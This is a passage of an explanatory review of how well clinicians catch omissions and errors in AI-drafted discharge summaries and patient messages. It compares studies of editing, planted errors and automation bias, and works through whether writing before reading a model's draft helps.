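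The different results in Kyoto and Seoul may reflect how good the drafts were. In Kyoto the raters liked the unedited drafts least, so the doctors had a lot to repair, and they spent several minutes on each summary. In Seoul the drafts were already more complete and more correct than the handwritten notes, so there was less to improve, and the median physician finished in 32 seconds.

The results in the table can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different scales and raters.

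| Study and measure | Clinician's own text | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*: comprehensiveness, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.72 | Not tested |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*: completeness, out of 5 (median) | 5.00 | 4.50 | Not tested |
| Imperial College London: approved with only minor changes | 70% | 92% | Not tested |
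| Takayama and colleagues: overall quality of discharge summaries, out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*: completeness, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |

### How an editor can add an omission

The simplest way is to cut for length. The residents at NYU removed an average of 396 characters from each draft and added 197. Much of what they removed was probably clutter, but anyone who shortens a summary has to decide what its next reader can do without. If Pettit's draft had mentioned the nodule at the end of a long paragraph about the CT scan, a resident thinking about Pettit's breathlessness might have shortened the paragraph to "CT: no clot" and felt that the summary had improved.

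An editor can also lose a true fact while correcting a false one. If the resident found out that nobody had booked Pettit's appointment at the heart failure clinic, the obvious correction would be to delete the sentence about it. The summary would contain one fewer hallucination, but the GP would no longer learn that the senior doctor wanted the clinic to see her. The resident should instead write that she still needs a referral.

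The researchers in Seoul found six omissions and one confabulation in the 50 drafts. The confabulation described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. A single confabulation is little evidence of how well clinicians catch mistakes, which experiments with planted errors measure better.

The researchers judged the omissions by checking whether the physicians had included the same facts in their handwritten notes. In 21 of 36 notes they had not, which the researchers took to mean that the facts were unimportant. That may be right, but doctors forget important things too, so a doctor and a model can both leave out something the GP would have wanted. At UCSF, all five of the physicians' most harmful errors were omissions.

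The Seoul study also happens to test writing first, because each physician had written a note on the same patient before seeing the draft. Their edited notes were still closer in wording to the model's draft than to their own earlier notes, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one physician's edited notes were about equally close to both. The physicians may still have used what they remembered, perhaps to add a fact or two. But they were editing text already on the screen, and nothing required them to compare it with what they had written an hour before.

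### Was shorter text better?

Whether a model leaves out more than a doctor depends partly on how long a summary the prompt asks for, because a longer text has room for more facts. The model's narratives at UCSF were more concise and less comprehensive than the physicians', as were the Dutch drafts. At NYU the model's drafts were longer, averaging 282 words against 226, and were still 30 words longer after editing. The attendings found them more complete but no less concise. In Seoul the drafts were the most complete of the three texts and the least concise.

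Longer drafts may not help, because the GPs who complained about discharge letters already had trouble finding the facts they needed in too much text. Pettit's nodule needs only one line in the follow-up plan. A short summary that includes that line is safer than a long one that doesn't, and probably safer than a long one that mentions the nodule only in the account of the scan.

The drafts at NYU also varied much less in length than the physicians' texts (a standard deviation of 31 words, compared with 135). Some physicians must have written very little. A draft of predictable length may help most when a tired doctor would otherwise have written a two-line summary, even if the draft is no better than the average doctor's work.

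### How reviewers count omissions

A reviewer needs some idea of what a document should contain to say that a fact is missing. The UCSF reviewers used the full set of notes as their reference. This is fairer than using the physician's summary, which would make a model that copied the physician's omissions appear to omit nothing. But if only the radiology report mentioned Pettit's nodule, and the reviewers saw only the clinical notes, they wouldn't count its absence as an omission.

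Reviewers can also decide in advance which facts matter. For *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, intensive care doctors listed the important events in patients' records, and the researchers checked how many appeared in the summaries. None of the three models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, found more than 40% of the events. A list makes the standard explicit, but the score depends heavily on its length. A summary that includes the five facts a GP needs could score very badly against a list of 50 events.

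Many studies have raters score completeness instead of counting omissions. This is quick and accounts for how important the missing information is, but it doesn't show which fact was missing, and raters often disagree. At NYU, pairs of attendings gave the same rating in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the question, though they were usually within one step of each other.

Studies also measure omissions in different units. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier studies of AI-written visit notes. In one, physicians checking their own notes found accidental omissions in 18% of them. In another, doctors found that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the note had left out. In several more, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. All of these could be true of the same tool, because omissions can make up most of a tool's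 errors even when it makes few.

### What three ambient scribes left out

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recorded or scripted, some with actors, so no real patients were at risk. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and passed 5,898 of the more important ones to two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Fox and colleagues told both to reject any they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 of the possible errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these. Omissions made up 23.1% of the 618 and occurred in 15.4% of the notes.

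The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. Its 111 findings amounted to about 47 distinct errors, because the searches often found the same error more than once. In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient. In a case of suspected gastroenteritis, its note kept the advice but not the reason for it. Other notes left out instructions about staying off work, or turned a warning to seek urgent help into routine follow-up advice.

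Someone said these facts aloud, whereas a doctor has to find the nodule in the chart. The scribes received no patient record, so they had no list of allergies or medicines to start from. A scribe inside an EHR might make fewer of these errors.

The figure of one note in three depends on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues had the same AI reviewer recheck 115 of the notes, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. Claude Opus 5 found errors in 27.8% of these notes under the strict instruction and 96.5% under the lenient one. GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% under the strict instruction. Fox and colleagues don't treat any of these as the true rate, but the strict count is probably low. Two clinicians checked 13 findings that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. They also confirmed 32 of 33 findings that the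 panel had upheld.

How strictly reviewers judge errors matters especially for omissions. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can identify an invented fact by checking the transcript, but calling a fact missing requires judging that it belonged in the note. Omissions are hard to detect automatically for much the same reason.

The panel also treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that the panel had rejected, ten of them for this reason. Under that rule, a discharge summary that mentioned Pettit's nodule in a pasted scan report but not in the follow-up plan would not count as omitting it, even though a GP who read only the plan would not order the scan.

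The AI scribes differ, as well as the reviewers. In one earlier study, the same reviewers found that omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's. Fox and colleagues didn't have clinicians write notes for the same consultations, so we can't tell from their results whether the scribes left out more than a doctor would. They cite a study that compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, where blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

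### How far the older results still apply

None of these studies of discharge summaries tested a model released in 2026. NYU used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and even Stanford's Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind current models. UCSF's count of omissions in GPT-4 Turbo's narratives is a poor guide to what a new tool would leave out, because current models are probably better at recognising which facts matter. However, the more recent scribes in the census still omitted allergies and diagnoses from notes that Fox and colleagues collected between June and August 2026.

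Some of the causes of omissions found at Stanford don't depend on how good the model is. A better model would still miss results that came in after the draft was written or were never sent to the model, unless the hospital refreshed the draft before discharge and gave the model more of the record.

Better models may also change how editing affects a draft. Clinicians are likely to improve poor drafts, like those in Kyoto, because there are many errors to correct. When drafts are already more complete than the clinician's own notes, as in Seoul, the clinician has fewer gaps to fill but can still cut something important.

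## How often do clinicians miss mistakes in a draft they are shown?

In the one simulation where researchers planted errors in drafts for patients, each error went unnoticed by at least 65% of physicians. Planting errors gives the clearest measure because the researchers know exactly which errors there are to find. They can also save a model's unedited drafts, list the mistakes and check which remain in the signed versions. This method uses the model's real mistakes, but the researchers have to find them first.

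### Four errors in eighteen replies

Biro and colleagues published the simulation in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to common questions from patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

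Each of the four planted errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only five noticed the error in the reply about the child. Nineteen physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, but that figure depends on how many errors the researchers planted. If physicians had an even chance of catching each error, only about one in 16 would catch all four. The share who missed each error is a better guide to how often physicians miss mistakes.

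For each error, between seven and nine physicians sent the reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the reply without correcting the error. A hospital that counts edits to check whether clinicians are reviewing drafts would have concluded that these physicians had reviewed theirs carefully.

Afterwards, 19 of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, because people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. If so, physicians would catch an even smaller share of a better model's errors, but patients could still be safer overall because there would be fewer errors to catch. In the simulation, more than a fifth of the drafts had a serious error and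 physicians missed at least 65% of these, so at least 14 in every 100 replies were sent with one. If a better model made such errors in 2% of drafts and physicians caught none of them, only two in every 100 replies would have a serious error.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. A physician writing alone would be very unlikely to make that particular typing error, but might well mistake the child's illness for a stomach virus. The patients were also fictitious, and physicians may check less carefully when nobody can be hurt, or more carefully when they know researchers will read their replies.

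### What emergency doctors corrected

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of drafts that doctors used for real discharges from a children's emergency department. The researchers, who posted the trial on the preprint site medRxiv, randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 59 children in the template group and 58 in the model group.

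Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

An abbreviation could have caused the same kind of error in Joan Pettit's summary. Doctors use "PE" for both pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. If a note said "CT: no PE", meaning no clot, a model might write that the scan showed no pleural effusion, even if the radiologist had seen one. Because that statement is worded normally and appears where a scan result belongs, a doctor is less likely to question it than an addition with no basis in the record. In Seoul, for example, five of six physicians deleted a mention of a splint that nobody had applied.

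The mistakes that remained seem to have done little damage. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential, in either group. Families understood the discharge information equally well whichever document they received. The gap between 18 and 6 shows that some errors are much easier to catch than others, but the numbers are small and come from a single department, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Both counts also cover only text that was in the draft, so they don't measure how many missing facts the doctors added.

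Review can remove most errors in the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. Wrong words are easier to spot in a dictated note because the doctor has already decided what it should contain, which may not be true of a doctor who opens a model's discharge summary. At NYU, residents edited drafts about patients they had never met, and the edited drafts still had slightly more confabulations than physicians' texts that had also been edited.

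### Oncologists' replies with and without GPT-4

A draft with no obvious mistake can also change what a clinician tells a patient. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, showed this in Boston with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. They created 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question for the clinic. Six oncologists first answered 26 of the messages each by hand. Later they each received 26 new messages with GPT-4 drafts, which they could edit freely. The researchers didn't tell them where the drafts came from, and in 31% of cases the oncologists thought a person had written them.

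The replies written by hand averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The researchers sorted the content into ten categories, such as education, self-care and instructions to come in. The edited drafts did not differ significantly from GPT-4's drafts in their mix of content, but they clearly differed from the replies the oncologists wrote by hand.

When the oncologists wrote without a draft, they more often told patients to come in or said what they themselves would do, such as prescribe a drug or order a test. The replies they edited from drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions about what to do if things got worse. The edited replies also recommended urgent assessment less often, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

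The oncologists judged that 12 of the 156 drafts could cause severe harm, or in one case death, if sent unedited, and they made larger changes to the drafts they considered more harmful. The phrases they added most often included "to come in". So they noticed some of the actions that the drafts had left out, but their edited replies still included such actions less often than the replies they wrote without a draft. According to TechTarget, the researchers, who published the study in The Lancet Digital Health, concluded that clinicians are still needed to add such instructions.

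Chen and colleagues also had two oncologists answer some of the same messages. The oncologists' agreement on which categories to include was barely better than chance when they wrote without a draft (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and moderate when they edited drafts (0.52). Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit, since patients with the same problem would get more consistent replies. But if a draft left out the advice to come in, two oncologists editing it would also be more likely to leave it out.

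Every oncologist first wrote replies without the model and later edited its drafts, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the differences, but they are unlikely to explain replies nearly five times as long. The study did not test a write-first workflow, because no oncologist wrote a reply to a message and then saw the model's draft for that same message.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

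Researchers have also planted errors in diagnostic advice, which clinicians use to reach a judgement rather than edit as a draft. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

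Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants given error-free advice listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

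These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the adjusted loss on the other three would be about 28 points. Some physicians never looked at the advice, so the loss among those who did may have been larger. The training did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice, and whether it helped at all is unknown because everyone in the trial had received it.

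Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who found the same wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, or heard it from a senior colleague, might have done just as badly, and few people would call that automation bias.

The trial can't separate the two explanations, because both groups were offered ChatGPT's advice and nobody received the same errors from a person. Researchers could test them by giving another group the same flawed text and saying that a colleague had written it. If this group's scores fell just as far, the wrong information would explain the loss. If they fell less, physicians would seem to be checking ChatGPT less carefully than they check a colleague. The researchers would also need a group that received the correct text under the colleague's name, because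 physicians may pay more attention to ChatGPT than to a colleague. In that case, they would gain more from ChatGPT when it was right and lose more when it was wrong.

A control group with no advice would show how much of the 14-point gap was harm from flawed advice. Correct advice may have raised the first group's scores, and the second group did not get it in three cases. If physicians working alone would have scored 79%, then correct advice would have added about six points and flawed advice would have taken away about six. Roughly half of the gap would then be due to the second group's lack of correct advice in those cases.

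In the Boston study, oncologists changed drafts more when they thought an AI had written them than when they thought a person had. This is weak evidence against the idea that clinicians trust text more because it comes from a machine. But the oncologists guessed the source after reading, and they may have suspected AI when a draft was poor and needed more work.

The objection is a good one, but it concerns the cause of the harm more than its size. A patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if the doctor would have believed the same advice from a colleague. The cause matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. If physicians rely too much on machines in particular, reminding them that the advice comes from a machine could help (a later trial tested warning signals). If wrong advice misleads physicians whatever its source, the hospital would do better to improve the advice or change when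 physicians see it.

### A trial in which the notes did not change

A much larger trial in working clinics found no sign that physicians had copied from a model. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised patients at two hospitals in western China and analysed 2,069 patients seen by 111 specialists. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed the patient before the consultation and wrote the specialist a referral report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. In the third group, the report gave only age and sex. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a chatbot report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for those who did not use it.

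Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who hadn't. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). They also found no significant difference between the two groups' notes in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

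The evidence is weaker than that, because the chatbot seldom disagreed with the specialists. Its reports agreed with the specialists' notes on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and on tests in 70.7%. They disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the note, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. If a report usually gives the diagnosis the specialist would have reached anyway, a specialist who copies it will write much the same note as one who ignores it. To find out whether specialists followed wrong reports, the researchers would have to examine those cases separately, because a few copied mistakes would hardly show in a comparison of more than a thousand notes.

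The specialists also had a different task from the Boston oncologists, who had a finished reply in front of them and only needed to edit it. The specialists glanced at a report, talked to the patient and then wrote their own note. The trial by Tao and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the experiments on drafts. It does suggest that a doctor can read a model's text without it visibly changing what they write afterwards, at least when they have seen the patient in between.

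### What clinicians report about their own checking

Experiments of this kind are rare, so hospitals often have to ask their staff how carefully they check. In the Romanian survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, conducted between January and March 2026, the 56 regular users said they verified about 70% of outputs line by line, and 36 of them had at some point found a clinically relevant error. Most of the 56 had used AI to write referral letters, discharge letters or discharge summaries, the kinds of document most relevant here.

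The 36 users could report only errors they noticed. The other 20 may have had drafts without errors, or they may have signed drafts without noticing the errors. Users also reported only whether they had ever found an error, so someone who found one in a thousand letters counts the same as someone who found one every day.

The survey found a moderate negative correlation between trust and checking (−0.31). People who trust a tool may check less, but people who check less will also find fewer errors, which gives them more reason to trust it. A survey taken at a single time can't separate these two explanations. General worry about errors doesn't seem to be enough to make people check everything, since 73.2% of regular users were concerned about factual errors, close to the 77.1% of other staff.

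Only 46% of the staff invited returned the questionnaire, and those who take checking seriously may have been more likely to answer. People's reports of their own checking may also be unreliable, since most physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues considered the drafts safe just after sending fictional patients messages that contained errors.

In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians described their approach to an ambient scribe as "trust but verify", though some admitted that they probably trusted it more than they should. One assumed that the scribe had accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician didn't speak. Even by reading every line of those notes, that physician couldn't have checked them against what the patient had said.

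### Why a missing fact is harder to notice

Pettit's resident could look up the false appointment, but nothing in the draft indicated that the nodule was missing. A doctor can recognise some false statements without looking anything up. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of the three ambient scribes in their earlier count recorded a physical examination after a telephone consultation.

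Confirming that a statement is true can make an omission easier to miss. The resident can read "CT: no clot", confirm it, and move on without asking what else the scan showed.

AI reviewers have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one that had a single error, which was either a missing fact or an added or altered one. AI reviewers then scored each note against the transcript of the consultation, and the researchers counted how often the flawed note scored lower than the sound one. A result of 0.5 would be chance. Across eight designs, the reviewers achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones.

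Rewording the question didn't make the reviewers usefully better at spotting omissions. Having them list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the better of two such methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. It flagged 36.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. With a list, reviewers can check for specific facts, such as a penicillin allergy, instead of asking whether anything is missing.

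People may not have this weakness to the same degree. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Fox and colleagues cite this result and suspect that the large gap is peculiar to AI reviewers. The replies to patients suggest a possible reason. A reply that fails to recognise a possible blood clot leaves out urgent advice, but the physician has to read the patient's message anyway, and the symptoms described there can reveal the problem independently of the draft. A wrong drug name can be easy to miss because it may differ from the right one by only a letter or two.

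A discharge summary rarely comes with such a prompt. The equivalent of the patient's message is the whole chart, and the resident uses a drafting tool partly to avoid rereading it. So physicians may well notice a missing warning in a reply of a few paragraphs as easily as a false statement, but still overlook that a discharge summary omits one line from a radiology report. No experiment here measured how many omissions clinicians noticed when they were planted in discharge summaries, which is the figure needed for Pettit's case.

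Repetition makes some omissions even harder to find. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they removed a fact from its main place but left it elsewhere, both of their improved methods failed. A human reader could miss the omission too. If Pettit's draft mentioned the nodule only in its account of the scan, the resident might remember seeing the word and assume the summary had dealt with it. To notice that a second scan was missing from the follow-up list, the resident would need to know before reaching the list that it belonged there.

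## Why might writing before reading help, and when could it hurt?

A resident who has already written "repeat CT in six months" will expect to find that line in the model's draft and will probably notice if it's missing. Writing first may also help the resident remember things that nobody typed into the chart. But it can also make the final summary worse, especially when the model is good.

### Judging before the draft appears

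A resident who writes first decides what Pettit's GP needs to know before a draft can anchor that decision. Researchers measure how strongly advice pulls on people by asking for an estimate before the advice and another after it. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

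Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a program suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 46%. The pathologist has moved 6 of the 20 percentage points toward the program's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study of GPs judging cancer risk in which the mean weight was 0.54.

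In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's predictions. Their final estimates depended almost as much on the prediction as on their own earlier figure, and they relied on the prediction more when time was short. Experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong prediction about 7% of the time. After two weeks they had probably forgotten their first estimates, so the second session was closer to reading first than to writing first.

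In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the steps in an experiment with 278 shoppers. They showed the shoppers four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The researchers altered real summaries to create contrasting versions, for example by turning praise for a camera into criticism.

The summaries influenced people's opinions more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position and could replace an impression left by a summary. For Pettit's resident, the chart corresponds to the reviews, so a resident who opens it after reading the draft might still correct a first impression. But forming an opinion about a camera or a dog leash is very different from assessing a hospital course, and the experiment did not measure whether people noticed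 missing facts.

### Remembering what the draft leaves out

Suppose Pettit told the resident on Thursday that at home she skips her tablets on days when she has to go out. If nobody recorded this, no model can find it in the chart. A resident who reads the draft first can still add it, but has to remember it while reading about something else.

Memory research gives some reason to think that reading a draft can make it harder to remember what the draft leaves out. *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes five decades of experiments in which people studied a list and then tried to recall it. Those who received some of the items as reminders often recalled fewer of the remaining items than those who received none. A draft that mentions the breathlessness, the heart failure and the diuretic might likewise make it harder for the clinician to recall the skipped tablets.

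Reminders can also improve recall under some conditions, which *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews, partly by bringing back the context in which the person learned the list. A line about Wednesday's change to tablets could remind the resident of Thursday's conversation. These experiments tested memory for lists rather than patients, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in a discharge summary.

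### Two lists instead of one

A clinician's own list gives them specific items to look for in the draft, but it works as a check only if they made it independently of the draft. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of how nurses check each other's medicine preparation, cites observations in which adherence to double-checking exceeded 90% but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

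A clinician who starts from the model's draft is in much the same position as the second nurse. Writing first removes the draft's influence, but the nurses' example also shows how easily people can appear to follow such a rule without actually doing so. A resident who glances at the draft before writing their own list gains very little from writing it.

### Commitment to one's own text

People tend to stand by what they have written. If a resident has included a nodule in the summary and the model's fluent version omits it, the resident will tend to keep it. The same tendency can preserve the resident's mistakes. If the resident has written the old dose of a drug and the model gives the new one, the resident may assume the model is wrong.

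*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, notes that people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgement, but also cites research in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. How firmly people hold to their first judgement therefore seems to vary with the task, and clinicians may hold to theirs less firmly when they can settle the disagreement by opening the chart.

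### Cognitive forcing and its early experiments

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think for themselves before they can use an automated answer. Before it was used with AI, cognitive forcing in medicine included checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requests to rule out an alternative. Pat Croskerry wrote about such strategies in 2003.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to delay an AI's suggestion with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

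When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% with forcing, compared with 49% for people with no AI, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with immediate suggestions.

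The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a pause. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, which is a problem if a hospital wants a safeguard for everyone.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, later tested cognitive forcing in AI-assisted writing with 214 participants. Before reviewing a draft, some answered questions about the AI's plan for writing it. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Also asking what would happen if a step changed brought no further benefit and may have done harm, so a hospital can't assume that more forcing is better.

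### Who goes first?

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers alongside the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who saw the AI from the start were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The AI was more accurate than either group, so disagreeing with it did not always help.

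The extra agreement came mostly from noncritical findings. This may matter for Pettit, because a small nodule on a scan for a blood clot is important but not urgent.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among radiologists who did not answer first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. They also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

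Radiologists have long faced the same choice with software that marks possible lung nodules. With a "second reader", the radiologist reads the scan alone and then switches on the marks. A "concurrent reader" shows the marks from the start. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed studies of both. In five second-reader studies, radiologists found 20.9% to 73.46% of nodules without the software and 38% to 85.66% with it. In three concurrent-reader studies, they found 64% to 72% without it and 80% to 84% with it. The scans and readers differed too much across studies for these figures to show which order is better. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found more of them with the software.

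According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, several studies found concurrent reading faster and only minimally less accurate. Radiologists also have an easier task than Pettit's resident, because they can accept or reject each mark on the scan instead of comparing two pages of prose.

### A worked example

An example with assumed percentages shows when the order of writing and reading should matter. Suppose a clinician writing alone omits any given relevant fact 20% of the time and the model omits it 10% of the time, independently of each other.

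In the read-first workflow, the clinician keeps everything in the draft. The draft lacks 10% of the facts, and the clinician notices 30% of those gaps, so 7% of the facts stay missing. In the write-first workflow, the clinician adopts 90% of the facts that only the model included and drops 5% of the facts that only the clinician included, perhaps because facts missing from the model's draft seem unimportant. Facts that both included stay in.

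| Who included the fact | Share of facts if the model omits 10% | Still missing after writing first | Share of facts if the model omits 2% | Still missing after writing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 0% | 78.4% | 0% |
| Only the model | 18% | 1.8% | 19.6% | 1.96% |
| Only the clinician | 8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.08% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100% | 4.2% | 100% | about 2.4% |

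With the weaker model, writing first leaves fewer of the facts missing than reading first (4.2% versus 7%), but with the better model it leaves more missing (about 2.4% versus 1.4%).

The result reverses because a clinician who writes first starts from a text that lacks 20% of the facts and has to add them one by one. If the clinician fails to add a tenth of those, about 2% of all facts stay missing, however good the model becomes. A clinician who reads first starts from the model's text, which has fewer gaps as the model improves. Under these assumptions, the two orders perform equally well when the model omits about 4% of facts.

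Small changes to the assumptions can move that point. Editors sometimes cut true facts from a draft, as physicians in Seoul did. If the clinician who reads first cuts 1% of the facts in the better model's draft, reading first also leaves about 2.4% missing. And if the clinician noticed 58% of the weaker model's gaps instead of 30%, reading first would do as well as writing first.

The assumed 90% adoption rate matters most, and may be too high. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before seeing a model's answer with its sources. After seeing it, they corrected 110 errors and introduced 23, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they adopted the model's correct answer only 64.3% of the time when their own was wrong, and gave up their own correct answer 35.4%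 of the time when the model was wrong.

If those two rates replaced 90% and 5%, writing first would leave about 11% of the facts missing with the weaker model, which is worse than reading first. If the adoption rate were 5%, the revision rate in the veterinary study, and the other assumptions stayed the same, writing first would leave 19.5% missing, almost as many as when the clinician works alone.

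These rates come from diagnosis, so they probably make writing first look worse than it is for summaries. A physician who accepts a different answer to a multiple-choice question has to give up their own, but a resident can add the model's potassium result to a summary and keep the nodule they had already included. It is also easier to add a fact that is plainly in the chart than to see an X-ray differently.

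### When both miss the same facts

The example assumes that the clinician is no more likely to omit a fact when the model has omitted it. That assumption will often be false, for instance when both rely on the same incomplete admission note.

Suppose the clinician still omits 20% of facts and the model 10%, but both omit the same 8% of facts instead of 2%. Writing first leaves 9.3% missing: the 8% that both omitted, 1.2% that the clinician failed to adopt from the model's text, and 0.1% that the clinician dropped.

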